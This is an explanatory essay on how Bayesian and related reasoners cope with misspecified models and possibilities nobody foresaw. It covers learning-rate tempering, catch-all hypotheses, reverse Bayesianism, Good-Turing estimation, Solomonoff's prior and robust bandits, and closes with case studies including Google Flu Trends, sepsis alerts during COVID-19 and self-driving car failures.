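The data were arguably contrived, and Grünwald and van Ommen themselves call the experiment "evilly chosen". A different standard prior largely solved the problem until they increased the share of easy points. Several non-Bayesian methods of choosing a model also had severe trouble with these data, so the weakness isn't unique to Bayesian inference. But Grünwald and van Ommen also cite preliminary work by Rianne de Heide, who found the same pattern in temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) extended the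 theory to a broader family of models and gave further real-world examples in which slower learning did substantially better.

Learning more slowly does not add a missing hypothesis. In the coin example, with η = 0.1, the odds for the 60% hypothesis after 100 tosses are about 3 to 1 instead of 82,000 to 1. After 1,000 tosses with the same proportion of heads, the odds are back at 82,000 to 1, so the reasoner still becomes certain of the wrong hypothesis but takes ten times as many tosses to do so.

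### Later results on the learning rate

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tested whether SafeBayes and three other ways of choosing η produced 95% ranges that contained the right value 95% of the time. In the simplest example, the model assumed the wrong noise variance. Slower learning can correct this error exactly, so if the true variance is twice the assumed one, η should be 1/2. All four methods worked when the error was small, but as it grew, the ranges from SafeBayes and one other method contained the right value less and less often. A method by Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin, designed to make ranges contain the right value at the intended rate, did best overall.

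Wu and Martin also estimated how much a patient's test result must improve before the patient feels better. When the assumed curve relating test results to how patients felt was badly wrong, none of the four methods gave trustworthy ranges. Wu and Martin got good results only when they dropped the curve and used Syring and Martin's method again, this time to update directly on how often each possible threshold misclassified patients.

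McLatchie, Fong and colleagues proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) that once belief has gathered around one hypothesis, any fixed learning rate η within a wide range gives almost the same predictions. Their result is consistent with Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, where the trouble arose before belief had gathered. Changing η can help with small samples, but it does not correct the poor calibration of a misspecified model.

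Nobody has found a rule for choosing η that works in general. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, compared five methods on a regression that left out one of the three inputs that mattered, a simple case of an unknown unknown. SafeBayes gave a roughly constant η as the sample grew. A method based on Bayesian cross-validation produced values that shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of data points. At that rate the total weight of the data stops growing, so the reasoner practically stops learning. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that in a standard regression with known noise, one proposed check gives the same result for every learning rate, so it can't be used to choose one.

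### Keeping several wrong hypotheses

Another approach is to combine the hypotheses instead of looking for a single best one. Stacking, the method in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, gives each hypothesis a weight, chosen so that the combined forecast best predicts data held out from fitting. For the coin, the best weights are 62.5% on the 60% hypothesis and 37.5% on the 20% hypothesis. Although both hypotheses are wrong, the combined forecast is 0.625 × 0.6 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.45, which is the coin's true probability.

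McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, build a similar idea into the updating of beliefs. Their method scores the combined prediction of all the hypotheses, instead of scoring each hypothesis and averaging the results. Belief still concentrates on the true hypothesis if the model is correct, but otherwise it stays spread out however much data arrives. They argue that this is closer to how scientists think, because physicists do not become more confident in the best-fitting version of a theory when they collect more measurements that no version can explain. However, the method has no simple rule for updating the old beliefs when one new observation arrives. It is also hard to compute, so McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026) develop an approximation in *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors*.

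SafeBayes keeps the reasoner from exploiting an average that outperforms every single hypothesis, whereas predictively oriented methods are designed to find one. Which is better depends on whether the user wants good estimates of the quantities in the model or good probabilities for the next observation. Both are limited to what the hypotheses can express in combination. If the coin landed heads 70% of the time, no mixture of the 20% and 60% hypotheses would match it.

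### When a misspecified model still predicts well

A Bayesian reasoner can predict well even when none of its hypotheses is true. Andrew Barron proved a result that Grünwald and van Ommen describe as almost free of conditions. If the observations are independent and all come from the same source, and the prior gives enough weight to the neighborhood of the best hypothesis, then Bayesian predictions will, on average over time, achieve a logarithmic score about as good as that hypothesis's or better. For someone who cares about that score, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) wrote in a longer version of their paper, "standard Bayes is just fine". Barron's guarantee is only relative to the best hypothesis, so it has little value if that hypothesis is poor.

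The model may also be wrong only about things the user doesn't need to know. In Wu and Martin's simplest example, the wrong noise variance did not affect which average fitted best, although it made the stated uncertainty wrong. And some decisions do not depend on the error. A gambler who would win two dollars on heads and lose one on tails should take the bet whether the coin lands heads 45% or 60% of the time.

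These statements all concern typical cases from an unchanging source. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has the unlisted disease from the earlier example. A model that diagnoses the other 999 well will have an excellent average score even if it gives the remaining patient a 92% probability of disease B.

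## Can a reasoner set aside probability for possibilities it has not thought of?

A reasoner can complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else", which the philosopher Abner Shimony called the catch-all hypothesis in 1970. It is true when none of the listed hypotheses is. Unlike a leak probability, which covers one finding at a time, a catch-all is an alternative to the listed hypotheses for explaining all the evidence together.

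### The catch-all hypothesis

Savage had already proposed such an entry in 1962, when Barnard objected that nobody can list every hypothesis. Savage thought it workable as long as one could honestly consider "something else" improbable, according to the extract in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015). In another extract, in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2017), the statistician Dennis Lindley gives the other hypotheses a prior of ε. Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1, and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance".

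Choosing the prior is only part of the difficulty. As in Laskey's formula, the calculation also needs the probability of the evidence if no listed hypothesis is true. Suppose a physician gives disease A a prior of 60%, disease B 30% and the catch-all 10%. The patient's symptoms have a probability of 1% under A and 2% under B. The results then depend on a third figure, which the physician has to guess:

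| Symptoms given the catch-all | Disease A | Disease B | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 27% | 27% | 45% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 89% |

Salmon (1990), in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, calls this the "utter intractability of the likelihood on the catchall". The catch-all includes every theory that nobody has thought of yet, and some of those theories would make the evidence certain. Estimating how probable the evidence is under the catch-all therefore means guessing the future history of science. Salmon's example comes from astronomy. Ptolemy's system could not account for the phases of Venus, and Copernicus's could explain why the stars showed no yearly shift only by placing them at distances that seemed absurd. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the sun circles the earth and the other planets circle the sun, explained both. For an astronomer who knew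 only the first two systems, Tycho's would have been part of the catch-all.

Salmon proposes comparing only the listed theories. In the table, A and B are equally probable in every row, because the catch-all cancels out of their ratio. This is enough for a scientist who wants to know which of two theories is better. But a physician deciding whether to give a risky treatment for A also needs to know whether the probability of A is 50% or 5%.

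Others doubt that the catch-all has a clear meaning. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that "everything else" makes sense only relative to a complete set of possibilities, which the reasoner by assumption cannot grasp. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies with the example of a wrapped book. The recipient has thought of novels and poetry but has never heard of short stories. She would still recognize a book that was neither a novel nor poetry, and if the giver loves experimental literature, she has good reason to expect one. De Canson adds that assigning probabilities to ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard.

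The example shows that people can sometimes estimate how likely their list is to be incomplete. It helps less with a calculation like the physician's, which needs the probability of particular symptoms given a disease that nobody has described.

When somebody describes a new disease, it takes part of the probability assigned to the catch-all "some unknown disease", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off" and worried that later theories would start with less and less probability. If the catch-all begins at 10% and each discovery takes half of what remains, the tenth discovery starts at about 0.01%, even if it is as plausible as the first.

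### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed a rule for the moment of discovery that does not require a catch-all. They called it reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that the reasoner had already considered, then

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B),

where P is the reasoner's probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it. The idea is that merely thinking of a new possibility provides no evidence for one old possibility over another.

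*How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* (Pettigrew, 2022) illustrates the rule with an example. Someone considers three possibilities for her friend Jan's politics, then thinks of the concept "leftist".

| | Liberal | Centrist | Conservative | Leftist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3/12 | 2/12 | 7/12 | not considered |
| After, if "leftist" gets 1/4 | 3/16 | 2/16 | 7/16 | 4/16 |
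| After, if "leftist" gets 1/2 | 3/24 | 2/24 | 7/24 | 12/24 |

The first three probabilities stay in the ratio 3:2:7. If she later learns that Jan is not a leftist, updating by Bayes' rule returns her to the probabilities in the first row. The rule does not determine how much probability "leftist" should get.

Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning your surprise party. It now seems reasonable to consider an affair less likely, relative to an innocent friendship, than you did before.

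*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) presents two cases that are harder to accommodate. In one, a guest in a flat hears someone singing in the shower. She thinks it must be either the landlord or Bob, a tenant, and gives each a probability of 1/2, so "a tenant is singing" also has a probability of 1/2. Then it occurs to her that there may be another tenant. If all the old ratios stayed fixed, "Bob" and "a tenant" would remain equally probable, leaving no probability for the other tenant. A sensible response would be to give each of the three people 1/3, which keeps the ratio between the landlord and Bob but raises the probability of "a tenant" to 2/3.

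In the other case, a fair coin is about to be tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then realize that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should both stay at 1/2, so the ratio between the probabilities of heads and "lion" changes. The two cases have the same logical structure but require opposite answers, so a rule that uses only the earlier probabilities cannot get both right.

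Defenders of the rule have tried dividing the change into two steps. In the party example, the reasoner would first add the new possibility without changing the old ratios, then change them in a separate act of learning. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial because nothing happens between the steps that could count as learning. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues instead that Mahtani's cases show that a theory of how awareness itself changes is needed before anyone can say how probabilities should extend to the new possibilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, generalize the original theory so that a discovery can also rule out something the reasoner had thought possible.

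Mahtani's own explanation is that the guest already had an attitude toward the other tenant. She would be only mildly surprised to learn of another tenant on her first visit to what looks like shared housing, but astonished if she had already stayed in the flat many times. This explanation is plausible for people, but a program such as QMR-DT has no background attitude toward a disease missing from its network.

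The rule also assumes considerable trust in the old probabilities. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, constructs a case in which slight doubt breaks it. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that two events are equally likely and 10% confident that one is twice as likely as the other, and acts on whichever view is most probable. A discovery then splits the first view into ten versions with 9% each, while the second stays at 10%. The agent switches to the second view, although the discovery gave no evidence for it. An agent that averaged the views would not switch, so the case depends on acting on only the most probable view.

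How people revise their beliefs seems to depend on the kind of surprise. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which participants did not systematically depart from the old ratios when the new situation contained elements of the old one. When a complete change of regime was possible, they eventually abandoned their old view of the situation. Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains these changes only loosely. He finds that the standard arguments for Bayes' rule, when applied to new possibilities, support three different rules, which range from no constraint to an implausibly strict one.

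Reverse Bayesianism applies only after somebody has discovered the new possibility, even where the ratios should stay fixed. Until a driver thinks of the potato, she divides all her belief among the listed causes.

### Expecting new categories

A reasoner can prepare for discoveries by reserving probability for them. Schipper describes an agent who expects to draw a red ball from an urn with probability 1/2, a blue one with probability 1/4 and some new color with probability 1/4. When a green ball appears, the agent divides the last quarter between green and the colors still unseen, and can keep the probabilities of red and blue the same.

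Good-Turing estimation is a way to work out how much probability to reserve for possibilities not yet seen. Alan Turing devised it while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose a mechanic's log contains 20 breakdowns: nine from dirty plugs, six from empty tanks, three from flat batteries, one from a chewed cable and one from a broken fuel pump. Two causes appear once, so the chance that the next breakdown has a cause not yet in the log is about 2/20, or 10%.

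We can see why by taking each breakdown out of the log in turn and checking whether its cause appears among the other 19. The cause is missing only for the cable and pump breakdowns, so two of the 20 would have been surprises. The mechanic can make this estimate without a list of possible causes.

However, the estimate assumes that future breakdowns come from the same source as past ones, so it fails if the neighborhood children take up the potato trick next week. It also assumes that someone correctly diagnosed every past breakdown, so silent failures make the list of causes look more complete than it is. For example, if a diagnosis program had recorded the chewed cable as dirty plugs, only one cause would appear once, and the estimate would fall to 5%.

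Bayesian nonparametric models build the same expectation into a prior. In one of the best known, the Chinese restaurant process, after n observations the next one belongs to a new category with probability α / (n + α), where the designer chooses α. The probability that it belongs to a category that has appeared m times is m / (n + α). With α = 2, after 20 breakdowns the chance that the next one has a new cause is 2/22, or about 9%.

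These models can also calculate the figure that Salmon thought intractable, because the designer specifies in advance what new categories tend to be like. Suppose a new disease causes each finding with a probability that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A patient with such a disease then has a 1/32 chance of having five particular findings. If three patients all have those five findings, the observations are 32 times as probable if they share one new disease as if they have three different ones. The model can therefore detect an outbreak of a disease that nobody has described, which is impossible with independent leak probabilities. But if a faulty batch of test kits produced the five findings, the model would still infer a new disease, because new diseases are the only kind of novelty it allows.

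Open-universe models extend this approach to objects. In an ordinary Bayesian network, the designer lists every object in advance. BLOG, a modeling language that Brian Milch, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced in 2005, lets the designer give a probability distribution over the number of objects. A radar model might include an unknown number of aircraft, each of which can produce blips on the screen, and some blips that are false alarms. From a pattern of blips, the program can infer that there are probably three aircraft, including one that nobody knew about. But if the designer had left out jamming devices, the program would most likely mistake Laskey's "ghost targets" for additional aircraft.

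Steele and Stefánsson observe that Sandy Zabell's treatment of unknown species works because its hypotheses are abstract enough to fit whatever species turns up. These models work for the same reason. They allow for new instances of a kind the designer foresaw, such as another cause, disease or aircraft, and the designer has to choose the kinds.

### A prior over every computable hypothesis

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that does not depend on anyone foreseeing the kinds. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the observations come from, and favors short programs. If x is the sequence of observations so far, written in binary, its probability is

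M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each additional bit halves a program's weight. To predict the next observation, the reasoner compares the total weight of the programs that continue x with a 1 to the weight of those that continue it with a 0.

If a computable process generates the observations, that process is among the hypotheses, even if nobody has thought of it. For example, one of the programs simulates a street where children put potatoes in tailpipes. Solomonoff proved that when the true process is computable, the predictions converge on the right probabilities. If the shortest description of that process takes K bits, the expected squared errors of the predictions sum to at most about 0.35 × K over an infinite future.

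No computer can calculate M(x) exactly. The sum requires knowing which programs will ever produce x, and no general procedure can determine whether a program that has not yet produced x eventually will. Running more programs for longer improves the approximation, but there is no way to tell how much weight is still missing. A practical version has to restrict the programs it considers, and the restriction can again exclude the truth.

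The prior also depends on the programming language. A program written in one language will run in another if an interpreter precedes it, so the two languages' priors differ by at most a fixed factor. With an interpreter of 1,000 bits, that factor can be as large as 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Enough evidence outweighs it, but a reasoner facing its first unforeseen situation may have very little. One could even design a language in which a chosen hypothesis takes one bit to write and so starts with a weight of 1/2.

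A reasoner faces a further difficulty when it is part of the world it predicts. Solomonoff's guarantee covers only computable worlds, and a world containing a perfect Solomonoff reasoner is not in general computable. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a broader version of this problem. A learner can have the truth among its hypotheses only if it is more expressive than its environment, and this condition fails when the environment contains other agents as capable as the learner.

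Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against every strategy in the class may lie outside it. If Alice uses such a strategy, Bob faces one he has ruled out. In an extreme case, Bob runs a copy of Alice's prediction program and always does the opposite of what it predicts, so Alice is wrong every time. The grain of truth problem is to find a general and natural class that contains a strategy that learns to do well against every member. Kosoy and Pathak report some progress on it but consider it open.

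### Sets of distributions

The approaches so far all end with a single probability for each event. Imprecise probability uses a set of distributions instead. Isaac Levi called such a set a credal set if it is closed and convex, meaning it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. In the physician's example, someone who refuses to guess the probability of the symptoms under the catch-all can let it be anything from 0 to 1. Disease A then has a probability between 5% and 50%.

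A reasoner needs a decision rule to act on a credal set. With the maximin rule, the reasoner calculates the expected value of each action under every distribution in the set, then chooses the action whose lowest expected value is highest. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about preferences.

The driver from the earlier section can replace the starter for $200 and, if that fails, pay a mechanic $400, or she can call the mechanic at once. If the chance that something else is wrong lies between 5% and 85%, replacing the starter first has an expected cost between $220 and $540. Calling the mechanic at once costs $400 in any case, which is less than $540, so the maximin rule favors it.

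Critics consider the rule too cautious. With the original 9% chance of another fault, calling the mechanic costs the driver $164 more on average than replacing the starter first, but if the potato trick has spread and the chance is really 83%, calling saves her about $130. Someone also still has to decide which disasters to leave out, because the rule becomes useless if the set of distributions is too wide. For example, if the set includes distributions under which either action is certain to end in the same $50,000 fire, both actions have equally bad worst cases and the rule provides no reason to prefer one.

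Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, combines credal sets with learning. Each hypothesis is a credal set, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the others open. For example, the hypothesis "The mechanic will get the car running for $400" can be true whether a dirty plug or a potato caused the problem, so a reasoner can rely on it without having thought of potatoes.

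Kosoy and Pathak study a simple form of this problem called robust bandits, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In each round, the learner picks an action, or "arm". An adversary then picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that arm, and the learner sees the outcome and collects a reward. The learner knows the class of hypotheses but not which one is true. Its regret after T rounds is

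R = T × V − (expected total reward),

where V is the highest average reward that any arm guarantees under the true hypothesis.

For example, if one arm's average reward is between 3 and 9 and another's is between 5 and 6, then V is 5. A learner that receives 5 per round has no regret, even if the first arm would have given 9 every time. This standard is less demanding than doing as well as possible in the actual environment, and it builds in the caution that critics of maximin complain about. The guarantee also requires the true partial description to be in the class. An outcome may be unforeseen in every other respect, but it must stay within the limits this description sets.

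Their main result is for a case where the arms and the outcomes each form a ball in ordinary geometric space, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis limits the average outcome by linear equations. Their algorithm keeps a region of outcomes that there is reason to consider possible. It plays the arm with the best worst case in that region, while adding a penalty for outcomes outside it instead of excluding them. When the average outcome strays too far outside the region, the algorithm enlarges it. Each enlargement is substantial, so the number needed is small, roughly proportional to the logarithm of T.

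The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly in proportion to √T, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks toward zero. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a weaker bound that grows as T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra used their notes to improve it to √T. Over a million rounds, this lowers the bound from about 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

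Small changes make the problem NP-hard, meaning that an efficient solution would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient solution. This happens if the outcomes are proportions that add up to 1, such as the shares of patients who recover, worsen or stay the same, if the arms form a general shape with flat faces, or if the equations that define the hypotheses become slightly more complicated. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct an example in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still computationally hard.

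## What happened when the world changed around statistical systems in use?

According to the theory of misspecified models, a system can keep giving confident answers after the world has stopped matching its model. This happened in five well-documented cases, involving an online flu tracker, a hospital alarm, hedge funds that traded by computer, and two makes of self-driving car. Each model had one of the gaps that Laskey distinguished: a variable lacked a value, a variable was missing, or a relation between variables had changed. People could have named some of these situations in advance, but none of the models allowed for them.

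### Google Flu Trends in the 2009 pandemic

In November 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took one or two weeks to appear, while Google's took about a day. To build the model, Google used a program that compared the 50 million most common searches with the official figures for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013, *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*).

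The finished model had only two quantities. Q was the share of all searches that were on the list, and I was the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The formula linking them was

log(I / (1 − I)) = a + b × log(Q / (1 − Q)),

where a and b came from the past data. This formula cannot distinguish a week with fewer sick people from a week in which sick people search less.

In the spring of 2009 a new flu strain, H1N1, reached the United States and caused the first flu pandemic in over forty years. Olson and colleagues measured the size of its first wave by adding up how far the percentage of medical visits for flu-like illness rose above the usual level each week. The total was 10.3 in the official data and 0.3 in Flu Trends. In New York City, where the wave was worse, the totals were 55.5 and 1.3.

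*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by staff at Google and the CDC, examined the cause. Searches about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up 48% of the search volume in the model, and searches about flu symptoms only 8%. During the pandemic, people searched for complications less than expected from earlier seasons, although searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the official figures. The reason is uncertain. The virus arrived in spring, when people may search differently, and in the first weeks people with mild symptoms seem to have gone to the doctor more readily. Both quantities in the formula could still be measured, but the relation between them had changed.

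A common measure of accuracy hid the error. Olson and colleagues found that Flu Trends had an R² of 0.91, out of a maximum of 1, with the official national data during the first wave. But R² measures only how closely two series rise and fall together, so an estimate that was always a tenth of the true figure would score 1. The agreement also depended heavily on two weeks of intense media coverage. When Cook and colleagues left those weeks out, they found a correlation of 0.29, which corresponds to an R² of 0.08.

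Poor engineering may have contributed. With 50 million searches to choose from, some will match a few flu seasons by coincidence, and the developers had already removed searches about high school basketball for this reason. The model did about as well on a season they had set aside for testing as on the others. But that season was also ordinary winter flu, so the test couldn't show how the model would perform in a pandemic. Cook and colleagues say this was an open question that couldn't be tested beforehand. Google's staff had considered the possibility of a pandemic, but they had no data from one.

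In September 2009 Google replaced its flu model with one that used about 160 searches and included data from the first months of the pandemic. The new model followed the timing of the autumn wave closely, but its national total was about a quarter too low. In the winter of 2012–13 its total was far too high, at 73.2 against 27.3 in the official data. Olson and colleagues suggest that media coverage had changed how people searched and when they went to the doctor. The data added in 2009 had corrected for an earlier change in behavior but not for this one. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, an article on tracking outbreaks online.

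### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that hospitals try to catch early. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, scores patients and alerts staff when a score is high. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases.

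| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020, less than four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

Part of the increase occurred because hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if all the emptied beds had belonged to patients without alerts, the share would have risen only to 953 / 6,634, or 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were newly admitted or had become sicker, and many of these patients presumably had COVID-19.

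Wong and colleagues did not measure how accurate these alerts were. Many may have correctly identified patients in danger, since more than a quarter of hospitalized patients in the first wave died or had to move to intensive care. However, hospitals' procedures for responding to an alert often assume a bacterial infection, and COVID-19 is viral. A score designed before the pandemic had no variable for COVID-19, so an alert could not show whether a patient had that or a bacterial infection.

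Nobody could have listed COVID-19 in advance, so leaving it out was not poor engineering. A sudden influx of very sick patients was easier to foresee. Wong and colleagues note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short, and that hospitals need to be able to assess and disable alert systems quickly.

### The hedge-fund losses of August 2007

Hedge funds are private investment pools, and by 2007 many of them chose shares by computer. A typical program bought some shares and bet against an equal value of others, so that market-wide rises and falls would roughly cancel out. In the week of August 6, 2007, several of these funds had their worst losses ever. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost at least 30% of its value, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wall St. humbled by hedge funds*. It had borrowed six times the money its investors had put in, which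 magnified the loss. Goldman Sachs (2007) announced that it and several outside investors were putting $3 billion into the fund.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, quote Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, as saying that the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures the typical size of a daily gain or loss. If losses follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the probability of a loss of more than k standard deviations is roughly

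e^(−k²/2) / (k × √(2π))

for large k, which shrinks extremely fast. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, worked out how long one would wait for such a day. The table compares their figures with those for a distribution that makes extreme losses more likely, Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

| Size of loss, in standard deviations | Normal distribution: one day in | Student's t: one day in |
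|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years | 7 months |
| 5 | 14,000 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 5 × 10²⁰ years | 19 years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years | 295 years |

When a loss occurs that a model predicts only once in 10¹³⁵ years, a wrong model is a much more likely explanation than bad luck. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) makes this argument about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 and whose partners spoke of a "10 sigma" event. Even if someone had initially given the t distribution a one in ten billion chance of being right and the normal distribution the rest, a single loss of 10 standard deviations would shift the odds to nearly 3 billion to 1 in favor of the t distribution.

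Dowd and colleagues consider the defense that real losses have heavier tails than the bell curve, and reply that a loss of 25 standard deviations would still be absurdly rare. The last row of the table shows that this is not true of every heavy-tailed distribution. But Viniar described several of these days in a row. Even under the t distribution, two in a row would be expected only about once in 22 million years if each day were independent of the one before, so something must have connected the days.

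Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy that each day buys the previous day's losing shares and bets against the winners. Without any borrowing, it lost 6.85% from August 7 to 9, or 7.6 standard deviations, and gained 5.92% on August 10. The rest of the market showed little sign of trouble on the first two days. Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. The sale moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, which then sold too. On this account, the missing variable was how much of the same shares other funds held.

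Khandani and Lo call this explanation tentative because it rests on indirect evidence. In a later paper with the same title (2011), they add that, starting on August 8, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily withdrew from the market. AQR Capital Management, another large fund manager, told its clients that the problem was a crowded strategy, not computer models. That defense is weak because a model that leaves out crowding is wrong whenever crowding moves prices.

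The managers could have asked how many rivals were using the same strategy, and they chose how much to borrow. But they would not have seen the danger in past data. Khandani and Lo's simulation showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when forced sales brought down Long-Term Capital Management.

*WARNING* (2010) explains that some managers shrink their bets after losing a certain amount, a sensible precaution if the model may have left something out. In August 2007 many funds did this at once. Their sales deepened the losses, and they missed part of the recovery on August 10. Goldman's fund, with its new money, rose 16% by the end of the quarter, according to Euromoney.

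### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the car's software was doing.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
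|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

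Two design decisions led to these predictions. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software predicted an object's path partly from a "goal" that depended on its type. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of following that lane. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal, because the design did not account for jaywalking. The software could still have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did. The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed, so each change erased the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road.

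The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 meters away and traveling at 45 mph, and it could have stopped in about 42 meters within the software's braking limits. The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within those limits. It then waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had added to prevent violent braking at false alarms. After that it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard when that would only reduce the severity of a crash, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

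The model included pedestrians, bicycles and positions on the road, but the goals it could assign to someone away from a crosswalk did not include crossing the road. This omission resembles a gap in an expert system's rules more than an error in a statistical estimate.

Any driver could have pointed out this gap. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated" risk of its software's limitations. The car's built-in Volvo emergency braking was off while the software was driving, and Uber had recently cut the test crew from two people to one. The NTSB identified the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been paying attention.

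After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions even when its classification changed. It ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018 and reported that the new software would have recognized a pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. Keeping the positions helps even with objects that fit none of the software's categories, because an object that has been moving steadily across a road will probably keep moving. Poor engineering therefore explains this failure better than it explains any of the other cases.

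### Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, where Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis. The outage affected 130,000 electricity customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on, and some blocked intersections. The company suspended its service and resumed it the next evening, Fortune (2025) reported.

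The model did include traffic lights without power. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and sometimes ask for confirmation that they are making the safest choice. A human gives this confirmation, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests came in at once that some cars waited in traffic for an answer. The 7,000 includes only successful crossings, so it does not give an error rate.

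A small increase in requests can cause a long delay. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 20 people can each answer two requests a minute. Together they can handle up to 40 a minute. At 60 a minute the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request has to wait 15 minutes. The arrangement works as long as the cars need help at different times. The power cut changed this relation between the cars by making them need help together, much as the forced sales of 2007 connected funds that had seemed independent.

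Power cuts are familiar, so someone could have planned for one of this size. Waymo came close to conceding this when it said, according to IoT Insider, that the outage had exposed limits in procedures dating from its early deployment. The company then began an update to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively, Smart Cities Dive reported.

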